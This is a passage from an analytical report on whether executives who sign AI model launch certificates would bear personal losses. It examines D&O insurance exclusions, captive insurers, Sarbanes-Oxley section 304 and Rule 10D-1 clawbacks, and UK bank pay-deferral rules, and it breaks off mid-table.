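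RSUI wanted the court to apply California law, under which an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act". Dole had its headquarters in California and bought the policy there, but the court chose Delaware law because Dole was a Delaware corporation and Delaware's rules governed its executives' duties. Anthropic and OpenAI are also Delaware corporations based in California, so they could argue for Delaware law on the same grounds, though a California court might not accept the argument.

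### When the company owns the insurer

A captive insurer is owned or controlled by the company it insures. Before 2022, lawyers doubted that a Delaware company could use a captive to provide Side A cover. Business Law Today's *D&O Game Changer* explains that the arrangement looked like a forbidden indemnity because the company funds the captive. Most experts advised companies with captives to buy Side A cover from an outside insurer as well.

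Delaware amended section 145(g) in 2022 to allow captive insurance. Premiums had risen, and some companies could not buy as much cover as they wanted at a reasonable price, according to Skadden's *Delaware General Corporation Law Amended To Authorize Use of Captive Insurance* (2022). AI developers may soon face the same problem.

The amendment came with conditions:

- The captive may not pay for illegal profits, deliberate crime or fraud, or a knowing violation of law, once a final ruling in the underlying case has established them. There is an exception if the company could lawfully indemnify the executive anyway.
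- An independent administrator must approve payments to current directors and officers, unless the company uses the same decision-makers as for an indemnity.
- If the captive is to contribute to the settlement of a derivative suit, the notice to shareholders must mention it.

These conditions are weaker than they look. The exclusion applies only after a final ruling, as in a commercial policy, so a signer who lied and then settled could still be covered. A Delaware company that is barred from indemnifying its executives for a derivative settlement can put its own money into a captive, which may then pay the settlement. The signer is still at risk if the company goes bankrupt before putting in enough money.

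### Exclusions for death, injury and damaged property

Directors' and officers' policies commonly exclude bodily injury and property damage, because companies buy general liability insurance for those. The exclusion does not apply to the stolen money in the example, but it could defeat many other claims, since injury and property damage are among the harms that a launch certificate is supposed to prevent.

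An exclusion's opening words largely determine which claims it excludes. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a type of harm with broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" it. If a model helps cause a fatal accident and the developer's shares collapse, the shareholders' claim is for lost money, so an exclusion of claims "for" bodily injury should leave the signer covered. If the exclusion says "arising out of", the insurer can argue that there would have been no lawsuit without the deaths.

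The same distinction affects a regulator's penalty. If a statute punishes a false certificate even when nobody is hurt, the insurer will find it hard to link the penalty to an injury. If the penalty applies only after someone dies, as it could have under SB 1047, the broader exclusion may well remove the cover. A legislature could therefore change who pays a penalty by making harm a condition of it, probably without intending to.

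General liability insurance doesn't fill this gap for the signer. The standard policy covers executives for their work, but it pays damages to victims, not regulatory penalties or compensation to shareholders.

Bloomberg Law warns that insurers may also use exclusions for cyber incidents, technology and professional services against AI claims. The officer in the bank example would need to check those exclusions too.

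### Who has paid in practice

Black and colleagues tried to find every case between 1980 and 2005 in which an outside director of a US public company personally paid damages or legal costs. An outside director sits on the board but doesn't manage the company. Settlement papers often don't show who paid, so the researchers searched court decisions and press reports and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers.

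They found 13 cases. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone, and 1,754 of those had settled by the end of 2004. The search may have missed some payments, particularly older ones, but the conclusion would change only if it had missed a great many.

Ten of the 13 cases involved failures of oversight, and in nine of those the company was insolvent. Several of the companies had little or no insurance, or had an insurer that disputed the claim. Directors of WorldCom and Enron made the largest payments. Twelve directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company, paid $24.75 million between them. Ten directors of Enron, an energy company, paid $13 million to investors and $1.5 million in a case over employees' pensions. In both investor suits, the investors leading the case insisted that the directors pay personally.

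One of the 13, involving the software company Peregrine Systems, later became much more expensive. When Black and colleagues wrote, its directors had been paying some of their own legal fees. Mondaq (2009) reported that six former directors had since agreed to a $55.95 million settlement, and that industry experts expected a large part to come from the personal assets of one or more of the directors. The insurers also contributed.

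A signer is an officer, so outside directors are an imperfect comparison. Officers know more about the business, which makes it easier to prove that they knew a statement was false. The closest evidence on officers is *How Protective is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013), which found that they rarely contributed to settlements with investors, even when the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed a serious penalty on them for the same misconduct. This is strong evidence that culpability alone doesn't make an officer pay investors, though it doesn't show who pays a regulator's penalty.

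The recent Meta settlement fits the pattern. Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers for $8 billion over violations of Facebook users' privacy. The case settled on the second day of trial in July 2025. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the defendants, who denied the allegations, agreed to pay Meta $190 million, which their liability insurance paid. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the court has since approved the deal.

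This was a derivative suit, so Delaware law would not have let Meta pay the settlement for the defendants. Zuckerberg could easily have paid the whole sum himself, but the insurance made that unnecessary. The settlement was only about 2.4 percent of what the shareholders had sought. Even a very large claim against a very rich executive can end without a personal payment if it settles for an amount the insurers will cover.

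### What insurers are excluding in 2026

Insurers have moved fastest on general liability policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review, one excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, another excludes only advertising and similar personal injuries, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reported. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't put it into anyone's policy, and Bloomberg Law described the rollout so far as limited.

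These forms don't change what a directors' and officers' policy covers. They can still hurt executives indirectly, because victims who can't collect from the company's general liability insurer have more reason to pursue executives personally.

Exclusions written for executive policies are rarer and much broader. The insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, among others (Crawford, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, 2026). DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) reproduced wording for the London market that applies to any claim arising out of the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Berkley's exclusion also applies to an insured's statements, disclosures and representations, according to *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard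 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). It is hard to imagine a claim over a launch certificate that neither clause would exclude.

A policy with that exclusion would be worth very little to an AI developer, since nearly all its work involves developing AI. Developers will presumably refuse it as long as other insurers offer something better. Crawford notes that not all insurers have adopted AI exclusions, and some prefer to cap payouts for AI losses at a lower amount or sell cover for them separately.

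Insurance brokers are resisting AI exclusions too. Marsh, the largest, told insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Aon, another broker, estimated that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to the same article.

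For the largest developers, the amount of cover available may be a bigger problem than exclusions. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reported. The company also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies list risks broadly when they sell shares, but insurers also describe limited cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and the head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told the Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover that doesn't exist.

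Anthropic's warning is about the company's own losses, so its executives may still have insurance. But the warning suggests that a catastrophe could exhaust the insurance and leave the executives relying on a company that was itself in trouble.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could put pressure on executives directly. He argued that if a developer recorded a safety problem internally under the September accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the record to deny directors' and officers' cover. Under a policy like Dole's, the record alone would not be enough to deny cover, because the fraud exclusion requires a final court ruling. The insurer would have a better case if the company had hidden the problem when it applied for the policy. The threat of losing cover might also discourage staff from writing problems down,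 which would make the developer less safe.

### Who bears what insurers exclude

An AI exclusion in an executive policy would not by itself make a signer pay. A solvent developer would still owe the signer an indemnity for most claims by regulators and victims, but it could no longer claim reimbursement under Side B. So far, insurers are mostly shifting the cost of AI claims to companies, and only a few have started to exclude AI from executives' own cover.

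Derivative suits are the main exception at a solvent company. If the insurers in the Facebook case had been able to rely on an AI exclusion, Meta could not have paid in their place, and the defendants would have had to pay themselves or continue the trial. The shareholders might then have accepted less, because a settlement is attractive partly because an insurer will pay it. A Delaware developer can replace the missing cover with a captive insurer, and a Texas developer can use the even looser arrangements that SpaceX's shareholders have approved.

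Signers at large developers would face a greater risk of paying after a catastrophe. Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors faced a real risk of paying when three conditions held at once: the company was insolvent and the likely damages exceeded its insurance, the investors had an especially strong claim, and the people most at fault were also rich. A developer that had recently sold shares on the basis of false safety claims could meet all three after a disaster. Its leaders may be rich enough for investors to pursue, although even their fortunes might cover only a small part of the harm.

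A small start-up with little cash and an AI exclusion in its policy could fail after one serious lawsuit, leaving its signer to pay for lawyers even if the certificate was true. Black and colleagues call this "can't afford to win", because a defendant may pay to settle a baseless claim when winning at trial would cost more. An honest signer at a bankrupt start-up could therefore lose more money than a dishonest one at a rich developer whose insurers paid for a settlement.

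## Checking whether past pay can be taken back

Unlike an indemnity or an insurance policy, a clawback increases what an executive loses by signing a false certificate. Two federal laws create clawbacks for executives of American public companies, and under both, the company may not reimburse the executive for the loss.

Both laws apply only after a restatement, a company's correction of financial statements it has already issued. A developer can release a dangerous model on the strength of a false certificate and still keep accurate accounts, in which case the signer loses nothing under either law. The two laws are still worth studying because they have quite different rules on two matters that anyone drafting a clawback for launch certificates will have to decide: whether an honest signer owes anything, and who must pursue the money.

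### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 304 covers only a company's chief executive and chief financial officer, who also certify its reports. They owe money when misconduct leads the company to break a financial reporting requirement so seriously that it has to restate its accounts. *In re: DHB Industries* (2010), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling usually known as *Cohen v. Viray*, sets out the section in full.

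Each officer must return any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay received in the 12 months after the company first published or filed the faulty statements. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. The pay must be returned whether or not the faulty accounts increased it, so a chief executive must return even shares received merely for staying in the job.

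The money goes to the company, but neither the company nor its shareholders can sue for it under section 304. The Second Circuit concluded that only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce the section, as another federal appeals court had held in 2008. The SEC may also exempt anyone it chooses. An executive's risk of having to repay therefore depends heavily on the SEC's willingness to bring these cases, which was very low in the section's early years.

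### Paying for somebody else's misconduct

The section doesn't specify whose misconduct counts. In 2010 a federal court in Arizona had to decide this in *SEC v. Jenkins*. Maynard Jenkins had been chief executive of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer where other officers had concealed a fraud. The SEC alleged that he had certified the inaccurate accounts and received bonuses and share profits while they were uncorrected, but not that he knew about the fraud.

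The court held that misconduct by the company was enough. It reasoned that a chief executive who collects a bonus or sells shares while investors are misinformed may benefit unfairly, even if the executive is misinformed too. Jenkins later agreed to return $2.8 million, as Posner reported in *SEC Succeeds in Faultless Clawback*.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas followed this reasoning two years later in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Baker et al* (2012). The SEC blamed two senior vice presidents of ArthroCare, a medical device company, for the company's false accounts, but sought to recover pay from the chief executive, Michael Baker, and the finance chief, Michael Gluk. Baker and Gluk argued that section 304 applied only to officers who had themselves done wrong, or at least that they should return only the pay that came from the fraud.

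Judge Sam Sparks rejected both arguments and refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the SEC could already recover wrongdoers' profits from their wrongdoing, so section 304 would have added almost nothing if it required personal guilt. He also thought that liability without fault would make officers watch their subordinates, since they could not "simply keep their own hands clean". A jury later convicted Baker of fraud over ArthroCare's accounts, but the ruling didn't depend on whether Baker was guilty.

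In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California reached the same conclusion in *SEC v. Jensen*, a case about a water-treatment company. The court also held that the SEC can sue an officer for certifying a false report, not only for failing to certify one. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in that court's territory.

These rulings offer a way to avoid the hardest problem with a launch certificate, which is proving what the signer knew. The unfair-benefit argument applies fairly well here, because an executive who earns a bonus from a launch has gained from the false certificate whether or not they knew it was false. But an officer can check accounts against bank statements and contracts, whereas even an excellent team may miss a dangerous capability in a model. Taking a year's pay from a signer who tested carefully would be harsh, and it might discourage careful people from taking the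 job.

### How a chief executive tried to pass on $186 million

DHB Industries made body armour. Its share price collapsed in autumn 2005 after revelations that the armour contained an inferior material that deteriorated quickly. Shareholders sued the company and its leaders, and in December 2006 the two sides presented a settlement to the court.

In the settlement, DHB released David Brooks, its former chief executive, and Dawn Schlegel, its former finance chief, from any duty to repay it under section 304. It also agreed to reimburse them for whatever they had to pay if a third party sued them under the section and won. Only the SEC can bring such a suit, so the second promise could only have applied to a suit by the SEC.

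In October 2007, DHB restated its accounts for 2003, 2004 and most of 2005. Later that month the SEC sued Brooks under section 304 for $186 million. The claim could be that large because the section covers profits from share sales as well as bonuses. If the SEC had won, Brooks would have paid DHB $186 million and DHB would have owed him the same amount.

D. David Cohen, who had intervened in the case, objected to the settlement, and so did the Justice Department. The parties offered to add a clause preserving the government's power to seek forfeiture, restitution and fines. Brooks accepted the clause only if the indemnity stayed in force. Federal prosecutors also told the court that at least part of Brooks's contribution to the settlement came from insider trading. The trial court approved the deal anyway in July 2008.

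The Second Circuit threw out that approval in September 2010, about two weeks after a jury had convicted Brooks and DHB's former chief operating officer on most of the criminal charges against them. No court had previously decided whether a company could indemnify an executive against section 304. The statute has no provision on indemnity, so the judges inferred the answer from its structure.

The judges' main reason was that Congress had given only the SEC the power to exempt executives. A company that releases or indemnifies its chief executive in effect grants an exemption. Even if the SEC won its case, DHB would pay and the executives would, in the court's words, "suffer no penalty at all". The judges added that section 304 exists partly to protect the integrity of financial markets, and that private parties can't bargain away a remedy a federal agency pursues for the public.

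The ruling explains why SpaceX's indemnity template excludes these repayments. Courts may not protect a launch certificate penalty in the same way. The Second Circuit relied most on the regulator's sole power to waive repayment, and a statute that imposed an ordinary fine might not give any regulator that power.

The judges did not need to decide whether an executive may insure against section 304, but they quoted an earlier case for the principle that people cannot insure themselves against their own "reckless, wilful or criminal misconduct". That principle would not obviously apply to an executive like Jenkins, whom nobody had accused of misconduct.

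### Rule 10D-1

Congress wrote a second clawback into section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The U.S. Code's *Recovery of erroneously awarded compensation policy* requires the SEC to bar stock exchanges from listing any company that lacks a policy for recovering pay. The SEC took twelve years to write the rule and adopted it by three votes to two. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*, the dissenters, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, thought it was too broad and prescriptive.

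Rule 10D-1 requires the company to recover the money reasonably promptly or risk losing its listing, even if nobody did anything wrong. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC at the time, justified this by saying the executives were never entitled to the money.

The rule covers all current and former executive officers who served during the period in question. Verdict's *SEC Expands Employer Cutbacks in Compensation for Erroneous Compensation Awards* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes the president, the heads of finance and accounting, any vice president in charge of a principal unit or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. A chief technology officer at an AI developer would almost certainly qualify, though section 304 does not cover that officer. A head of safety might qualify too, especially if a model cannot go on sale without their signature.

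Two kinds of restatement count:

- A "Big R" restatement corrects an error that was serious enough to make the old accounts materially wrong, and the company has to reissue them.
- A "little r" restatement corrects a smaller error that would make the current year's accounts materially wrong if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once.

SEC staff estimated that "little r" restatements might be about three times as common, so including them greatly widened the rule.

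The company looks back over the three completed financial years before the date it had to restate its accounts. *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* (Zischke and Sherman, 2025) explains that this is the date the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, or the date a court or regulator ordered one, if that came earlier. A board can't protect an old bonus by postponing its decision, because the three years are then counted back from when it should have decided.

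The rule covers only "incentive-based" pay, which depends at least partly on a financial measure such as profit, revenue or the share price. Salary doesn't count, and neither do shares an executive receives just for staying. A bonus for launching a model by June normally wouldn't count either, even though it's the bonus most likely to tempt someone into signing a false certificate.

The exceptions are narrow. A company may stop pursuing the money if it has documented an attempt to recover it and paying others to help would cost more than the amount it could recover. It may also stop if recovery would break a foreign law that was already in force in November 2022, or would cause a broad employee retirement plan to lose its tax status. The rule has no exception for an executive who acted honestly, or for a board that would prefer not to pursue the money.

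### One restatement under both laws

Suppose a listed AI developer pays its chief executive a bonus of 0.2 percent of operating profit. The company reports a profit of $1.5 billion for 2027, files its accounts in February 2028 and pays the executive $3 million in March. A year later the board discovers that the true profit was $1.2 billion and concludes that it must restate the accounts.

Under Rule 10D-1 the company recalculates the bonus from the corrected figure:

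- Bonus paid: 0.2 percent of $1.5 billion = $3 million
- Bonus on the corrected profit: 0.2 percent of $1.2 billion = $2.4 million
- Amount to return: $3 million − $2.4 million = $600,000

The executive owes all $600,000, even if much of it went to tax, because the company calculates the excess before tax under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. The executive may be able to get some of the tax back separately. If part of the bonus had depended on the share price, the company would have to estimate how much lower the price would have been with correct accounts, and keep a record of its reasoning.

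Now suppose somebody had falsified the profit deliberately, without the chief executive's knowledge. During the 12 months after the February filing, the executive also received $4 million of shares for staying in the job and made a $5 million profit from selling other shares. Under section 304, the SEC could demand the whole bonus, the shares and the profit, a total of $12 million, which is 20 times the amount due under Rule 10D-1.

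The finance chief would face the same kind of claim under section 304, but the chief technology officer would owe nothing under that section, even if they had falsified the figures. If the misstatement was an honest mistake, nobody would owe anything under section 304, but Rule 10D-1 would still require the company to recover the $600,000.

### Who may cover the executive's loss

Rule 10D-1, as reproduced by PwC, forbids a company from indemnifying an executive "against the loss of erroneously awarded compensation". The ban has no good-faith exception, so the presumptions and deadlines in an indemnity contract don't help the executive.

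In its release adopting the rule, the SEC extended the ban to insurance premiums. An executive may buy a policy that covers a future clawback, but the company may not pay or reimburse the premiums. This is stricter than the usual treatment of directors' and officers' insurance.

The distinction makes sense because an executive who pays the premium still bears a cost, and an insurer may charge more if the company's accounts look unreliable. But once the executive has bought the policy, the premium is fixed, and catching an error no longer saves them the full amount of the clawback. A company could also help indirectly by raising the executive's salary by about the cost of the premium, and its reason would be hard to prove unless somebody had written it down.

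National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) objected that the rule itself never mentions insurance. The objection is strong because corporate law has long distinguished the two, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in the Dole case. Since 2019, federal courts have deferred to an agency's reading of its own rule only where the rule is genuinely ambiguous, and a judge might well find the word "indemnifying" unambiguous.

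A company would be unwise to test this, since a few thousand dollars of premium isn't worth a dispute over its listing. Drafters of a launch certificate law can avoid the dispute by including the word "insurance" in the statute.

It is less clear whether the ban on indemnity covers legal costs. Ali Nardali, a lawyer at K&L Gates, argued in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2023) that the SEC used "indemnification" broadly in its release, so the ban also stops a company from paying an executive's lawyers in a clawback dispute. The opposing argument is that the rule's text bans indemnity only for the lost pay, and legal fees are not pay. If an executive shows that the company miscalculated and is owed nothing, Delaware's rule on successful defences could entitle the executive to reimbursement of legal costs, provided a court accepts that a dispute over pay arises from the executive's role as an officer.

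The answer could matter more than the clawback itself. In the example above, an executive who had to spend $300,000 of their own money to contest a $600,000 demand would probably give up, even with a decent defence. A broad ban therefore makes recovery quicker and cheaper, but partly because it discourages executives from contesting demands even when they are right.

### What the SEC and companies have recovered

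The sums recovered under Rule 10D-1 have been small. Ervine (2026), in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*, summarised a survey of company disclosures by Mark Borges of Compensia, a pay consultancy. By August 2026, 118 companies had reported whether they needed to recover pay, and 19 had found that they did. Recoveries totalled $9.8 million, with a median of $193,000 and a maximum of $3.8 million.

Olga Usvyatsky, who writes a newsletter on corporate disclosures, has counted the companies that ticked the relevant boxes on their annual reports. Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*, gives the figures for the first half of each year:

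| Companies reporting | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected error in past accounts | 206 | 169 | 142 |
| An analysis of whether to recover pay | 29 | 70 | 57 |
| Pay recovered | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The gap between the first two rows is puzzling, because a company that restates should usually have to do the analysis. Ervine was also surprised, and suggested that more of the corrections may have been voluntary than she had realised. The low figures in the last row are easier to understand, because a company recovers nothing if the executives' bonuses didn't depend on the wrong number, or if correcting it would have left the bonuses unchanged.

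The recoveries show how much an executive can expect to lose, and $193,000 would matter little to a senior executive at a large AI developer. They don't show how much executives fear the rule, and a low total could even mean that companies have become more careful with their accounts.

Section 304 claims can be far larger, but the SEC has to bring them. In December 2025 it sued three former executives of Ammo, an ammunition company that also ran an online gun marketplace. The SEC's *Fred W. Wagenhals, Robert D. Wiley, and Christopher D. Larson* describes a complaint that combines false-certification claims with section 304 claims for pay. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Still Pursuing Accounting Fraud* (2026) notes that the SEC wants Wagenhals and Wiley to reimburse the company, and that it also seeks civil penalties and bans from office. Here the SEC added the clawback to a fraud case, whereas the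 clawback was the only claim against Jenkins and Baker.

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 financial year, down from 456 the year before, and the money it won fell by about 59 percent, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Two-thirds of its standalone cases still named at least one individual, and the agency describes the decline as a retooling. These totals don't show how many cases involved section 304, but they illustrate the danger of letting only one agency enforce a penalty.

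### The SEC's proposal of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a large rewrite of the rules on how companies disclose executive pay. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) confirms that companies' duties to recover pay would stay the same. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1, the pay-recovery rule, for amendment.

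The public would learn less about how companies carry out those duties. Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that the proposal would remove both clawback boxes from the cover of the annual report, and that a company would no longer have to explain why a restatement did not require recovery. Usvyatsky's counts rely on those boxes. Without the explanations, an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had nothing to recover or had calculated the amount in its executives' favor.

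Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the clawback disclosures would use a narrower definition of "named executive officers", limited for most companies to the chief executive and chief financial officer. If a chief technology officer signed launch certificates, that officer's pay would still be subject to recovery, but investors might learn much less about it.

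In *SEC Proposes Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), Duane Morris expects that if the SEC adopts final rules on the proposal in 2027, most companies would first apply them in documents filed in 2029. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* notes that President Trump's two new nominees to the commission could change the result.

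### An unsafe launch with accurate accounts

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that report to the SEC, and some that have filed to sell shares | Those listed on a US exchange |
| Executives | Chief executive and finance chief | All executive officers, including former ones |
| Trigger | A restatement caused by misconduct | Any required restatement |
| Must the executive be at fault? | No | No |
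| Period | 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Three completed financial years before the restatement |
| Amount | All bonuses, incentive pay and share awards, plus profits from selling shares | Only the excess over what correct accounts would have produced |
| Who pursues the money | The SEC | The company |
| May the company reimburse the executive? | No, according to *Cohen v. Viray* | No |
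| Amount due after an unsafe launch with accurate accounts | Nothing | Nothing |

To see why the last row is the same for both laws, suppose the chief executive of a listed developer signs a false certificate in March and releases the model. Sales and the share price rise sharply. The executive collects a $3 million revenue bonus and a $10 million award linked to the share price, and makes a $20 million profit from selling shares. In October, attackers shut down a regional power grid with the model's help, and the share price collapses.

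The company earned the revenue and recorded it correctly. When the lawsuits arrive, the company records their cost in the period in which it becomes liable, which doesn't make the earlier accounts wrong. With no restatement, the executive keeps all $33 million under these two laws. Investors overpaid for the shares because they believed a false statement about safety, but the law treats that as a possible fraud claim, with the settlement and insurance problems such claims bring.

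Courts are unlikely to extend section 304 to cases without an accounting restatement. In the Baker decision, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas contrasted ArthroCare with a 2008 case in which another judge dismissed a section 304 claim because the company never filed a restatement. If the developer's annual report repeated the false safety claim, the company might have to correct the text, but the correction would not be an accounting restatement.

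An unsafe launch can still lead to a restatement indirectly. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the developer's managers knew before filing the annual accounts that they would have to compensate the grid's customers, and left the cost out, the accounts would be wrong. A clawback might then follow, though an executive who had recorded the cost properly would keep the money. The amount taken back would depend on the size of the omitted cost and the executive's bonus formula.

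DHB's case was similar. The company sold defective armour to people whose lives depended on it, but the SEC had a claim against Brooks under section 304 only because DHB's accounts were also false.

Rule 10D-1 does not cover unlisted developers, so it will apply to Anthropic and OpenAI only once their shares are listed. Zischke and Sherman note that even then it covers only pay that executives received while the company was listed, so it excludes what they earned in the years of rapid growth beforehand.

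Section 304 may apply slightly sooner. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act defines an "issuer" to include a company that has filed a registration statement and not withdrawn it, so Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief could already be covered. A confidential draft like OpenAI's probably doesn't count as a filing. In either case the SEC would still have to show misconduct and a restatement.

### Recovery policies that go further

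Rule 10D-1 sets only a minimum. Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements* reports a survey by the pay consultancy FW Cook in which about two-thirds of companies applied their clawback policies to more executives than the rule requires, and about two-thirds included kinds of pay that the rule leaves out. Many would also recover pay for misconduct or a breach of company policy, even without a restatement.

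Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta develop advanced AI models and have shares listed in the United States, so each must have a policy that satisfies Rule 10D-1. The rule does not require that policy to cover safety failures, so any protection against a false launch certificate has to come from terms the company adds voluntarily, and depends on how those terms define the events that allow pay to be recovered. The required policy is an exhibit to the annual report, but a broader one may appear only in the company's proxy statement (the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting) or in the contracts under which executives receive shares.

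Three common types of trigger would treat a false certificate very differently:

| Trigger in the policy | Signer knew it was false | Signer did not read the evidence | Signer was honestly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct that leads to a restatement | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Breach of the law or company policy | Recovery allowed | Recovery allowed if a law or policy required the review | Usually no recovery |
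| Conduct that seriously harms the company's finances or reputation | Recovery allowed once the harm occurs | Probably the same | Depends on whether the policy requires fault |

A policy with the second trigger is the easiest to adapt. The developer would only need an internal rule that the signer must review specified test results before signing. Skipping the review would put the signer's pay at risk even if the model hurt nobody. Under the third trigger, a false certificate goes unpunished if no harm happens to follow.

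The table uses "allowed" because voluntary policies usually let the board recover pay without requiring it to. The board has the same reasons to hesitate here as when deciding whether to refuse an indemnity. Rule 10D-1's indemnity ban covers only pay that a restatement shows to be excessive, so a board could take back a bonus under its own policy and later agree to compensate the executive for the loss in a departure deal.

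Section 221 of California's Labor Code also forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid, and a bonus can count as wages once the employee has earned it. A company recovering pay under Rule 10D-1 can argue that federal law overrides the state's rule, but a company enforcing only its own policy cannot. Such a company should make clear in advance that the executive has not fully earned the bonus until the company can no longer recover it.

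Boards do sometimes pursue large sums. In 2021 McDonald's recovered cash and shares worth more than $105 million from its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, who had concealed sexual relationships with employees when negotiating his severance deal. McDonald's had not restated its accounts, yet it recovered more than ten times as much from one man as all the companies in Borges's survey had recovered under Rule 10D-1. The case involved an executive who had already left, clear documentary evidence that he had lied, and a board angry about the lie. A dispute over a launch certificate may not have all three.

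Some founders may have almost no pay to recover. Mark Zuckerberg has for years taken a $1 salary from Meta, with no bonus or share awards, and his fortune comes from shares he already owns. A recovery policy limited to pay would barely affect him. Section 304 would at least cover his profits from selling shares, and a launch certificate law aimed at founders would need a similar provision.

Someone also has to find the executive and collect the pay. Two companies in Borges's survey waived repayment, one of them because it could not contact its former executives. Rule 10D-1 has no exception for that.

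## Checking how much pay is still withheld

Deferral avoids the main weakness of a clawback because the company still holds the money. UK rules require banks to use both, and keep senior bankers' bonuses at risk for years.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets these rules in the *Remuneration* part of the PRA Rulebook. Its supervisory statement *Remuneration* (2025) explains how the PRA expects banks to apply them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers and behave in markets, has its own pay code for the same banks. Since October 2025 that code has largely referred to the PRA's rules, which the FCA can enforce as if they were its own.

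### Who has to wait for their money

The strictest rules apply to "material risk takers", people whose work significantly affects a bank's risks. They include directors, senior managers, heads of important business units and managers of areas such as information security. They also include anyone who can approve or veto a new product, whether alone or as a voting member of a committee. If an AI developer copied this definition, it would cover whoever signs a launch certificate and the whole launch committee.

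Small banks don't have to defer pay or apply malus and clawback. Larger banks don't have to defer pay for a risk taker who earns no more than £660,000 in total, if no more than 33 percent of that is variable pay (bonuses and other awards that depend on performance). The PRA kept the 33 percent limit because people who rely heavily on bonuses have more reason to take imprudent risks.

### The rules before and after October 2025

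The regulators relaxed the rules considerably in October 2025. The PRA's final policy statement, *PS21/25* (2025), cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers from seven years to four, rather than the five originally proposed. The table compares the new rules for a highly paid senior manager with the earlier text in the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration Structures* chapter.

| | Before the reform | Since the reform |
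|---|---|---|
| Minimum share withheld | 60 percent of the whole award, if it was £500,000 or more | 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest |
| Minimum deferral | Seven years | Four years |
| First instalment | After three years | After one year |
| Payment in shares or similar instruments | At least half of both the immediate part and the withheld part | At least half of the award overall |
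| Time the executive must then keep the shares | 12 months for immediate shares, 6 to 12 months for withheld ones | 12 months for immediate shares, none for withheld ones |
| Clawback | Seven years from the award, extendable to ten | The same |

Payment in shares penalizes an executive automatically, because they lose money if the bank's share price falls. It can also tempt them to hide a problem until they can sell the shares, so the bank also needs the power to cancel the award.

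Banks may apply the shorter schedule to awards they made before the reform and haven't yet paid out. An executive can therefore receive all of a bonus awarded in early 2024 years before 2031, when the last of it would have stopped being at risk under the old schedule. If a launch certificate law let companies shorten existing schedules too, a signer could have less pay at risk after the launch.

### A bonus of £1 million, year by year

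Suppose a bank awards a senior manager a £1 million bonus. It withholds the minimum and pays the withheld part in equal yearly instalments, and its share price never changes.

- Under the old rules, the bank withholds 60 percent of £1 million, which is £600,000. It pays five instalments of £120,000, from the third anniversary to the seventh.
- Under the new rules, it withholds 40 percent of £660,000 (£264,000) plus 60 percent of £340,000 (£204,000), a total of £468,000. It pays four instalments of £117,000, from the first anniversary to the fourth.

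The bank can cancel the withheld money through malus. It can recover the rest only through a clawback.

| Years since the award | Old rules: bank can cancel | Old rules: bank must recover | New rules: bank can cancel | New rules: bank must recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £400,000 | £468,000 | £532,000 |
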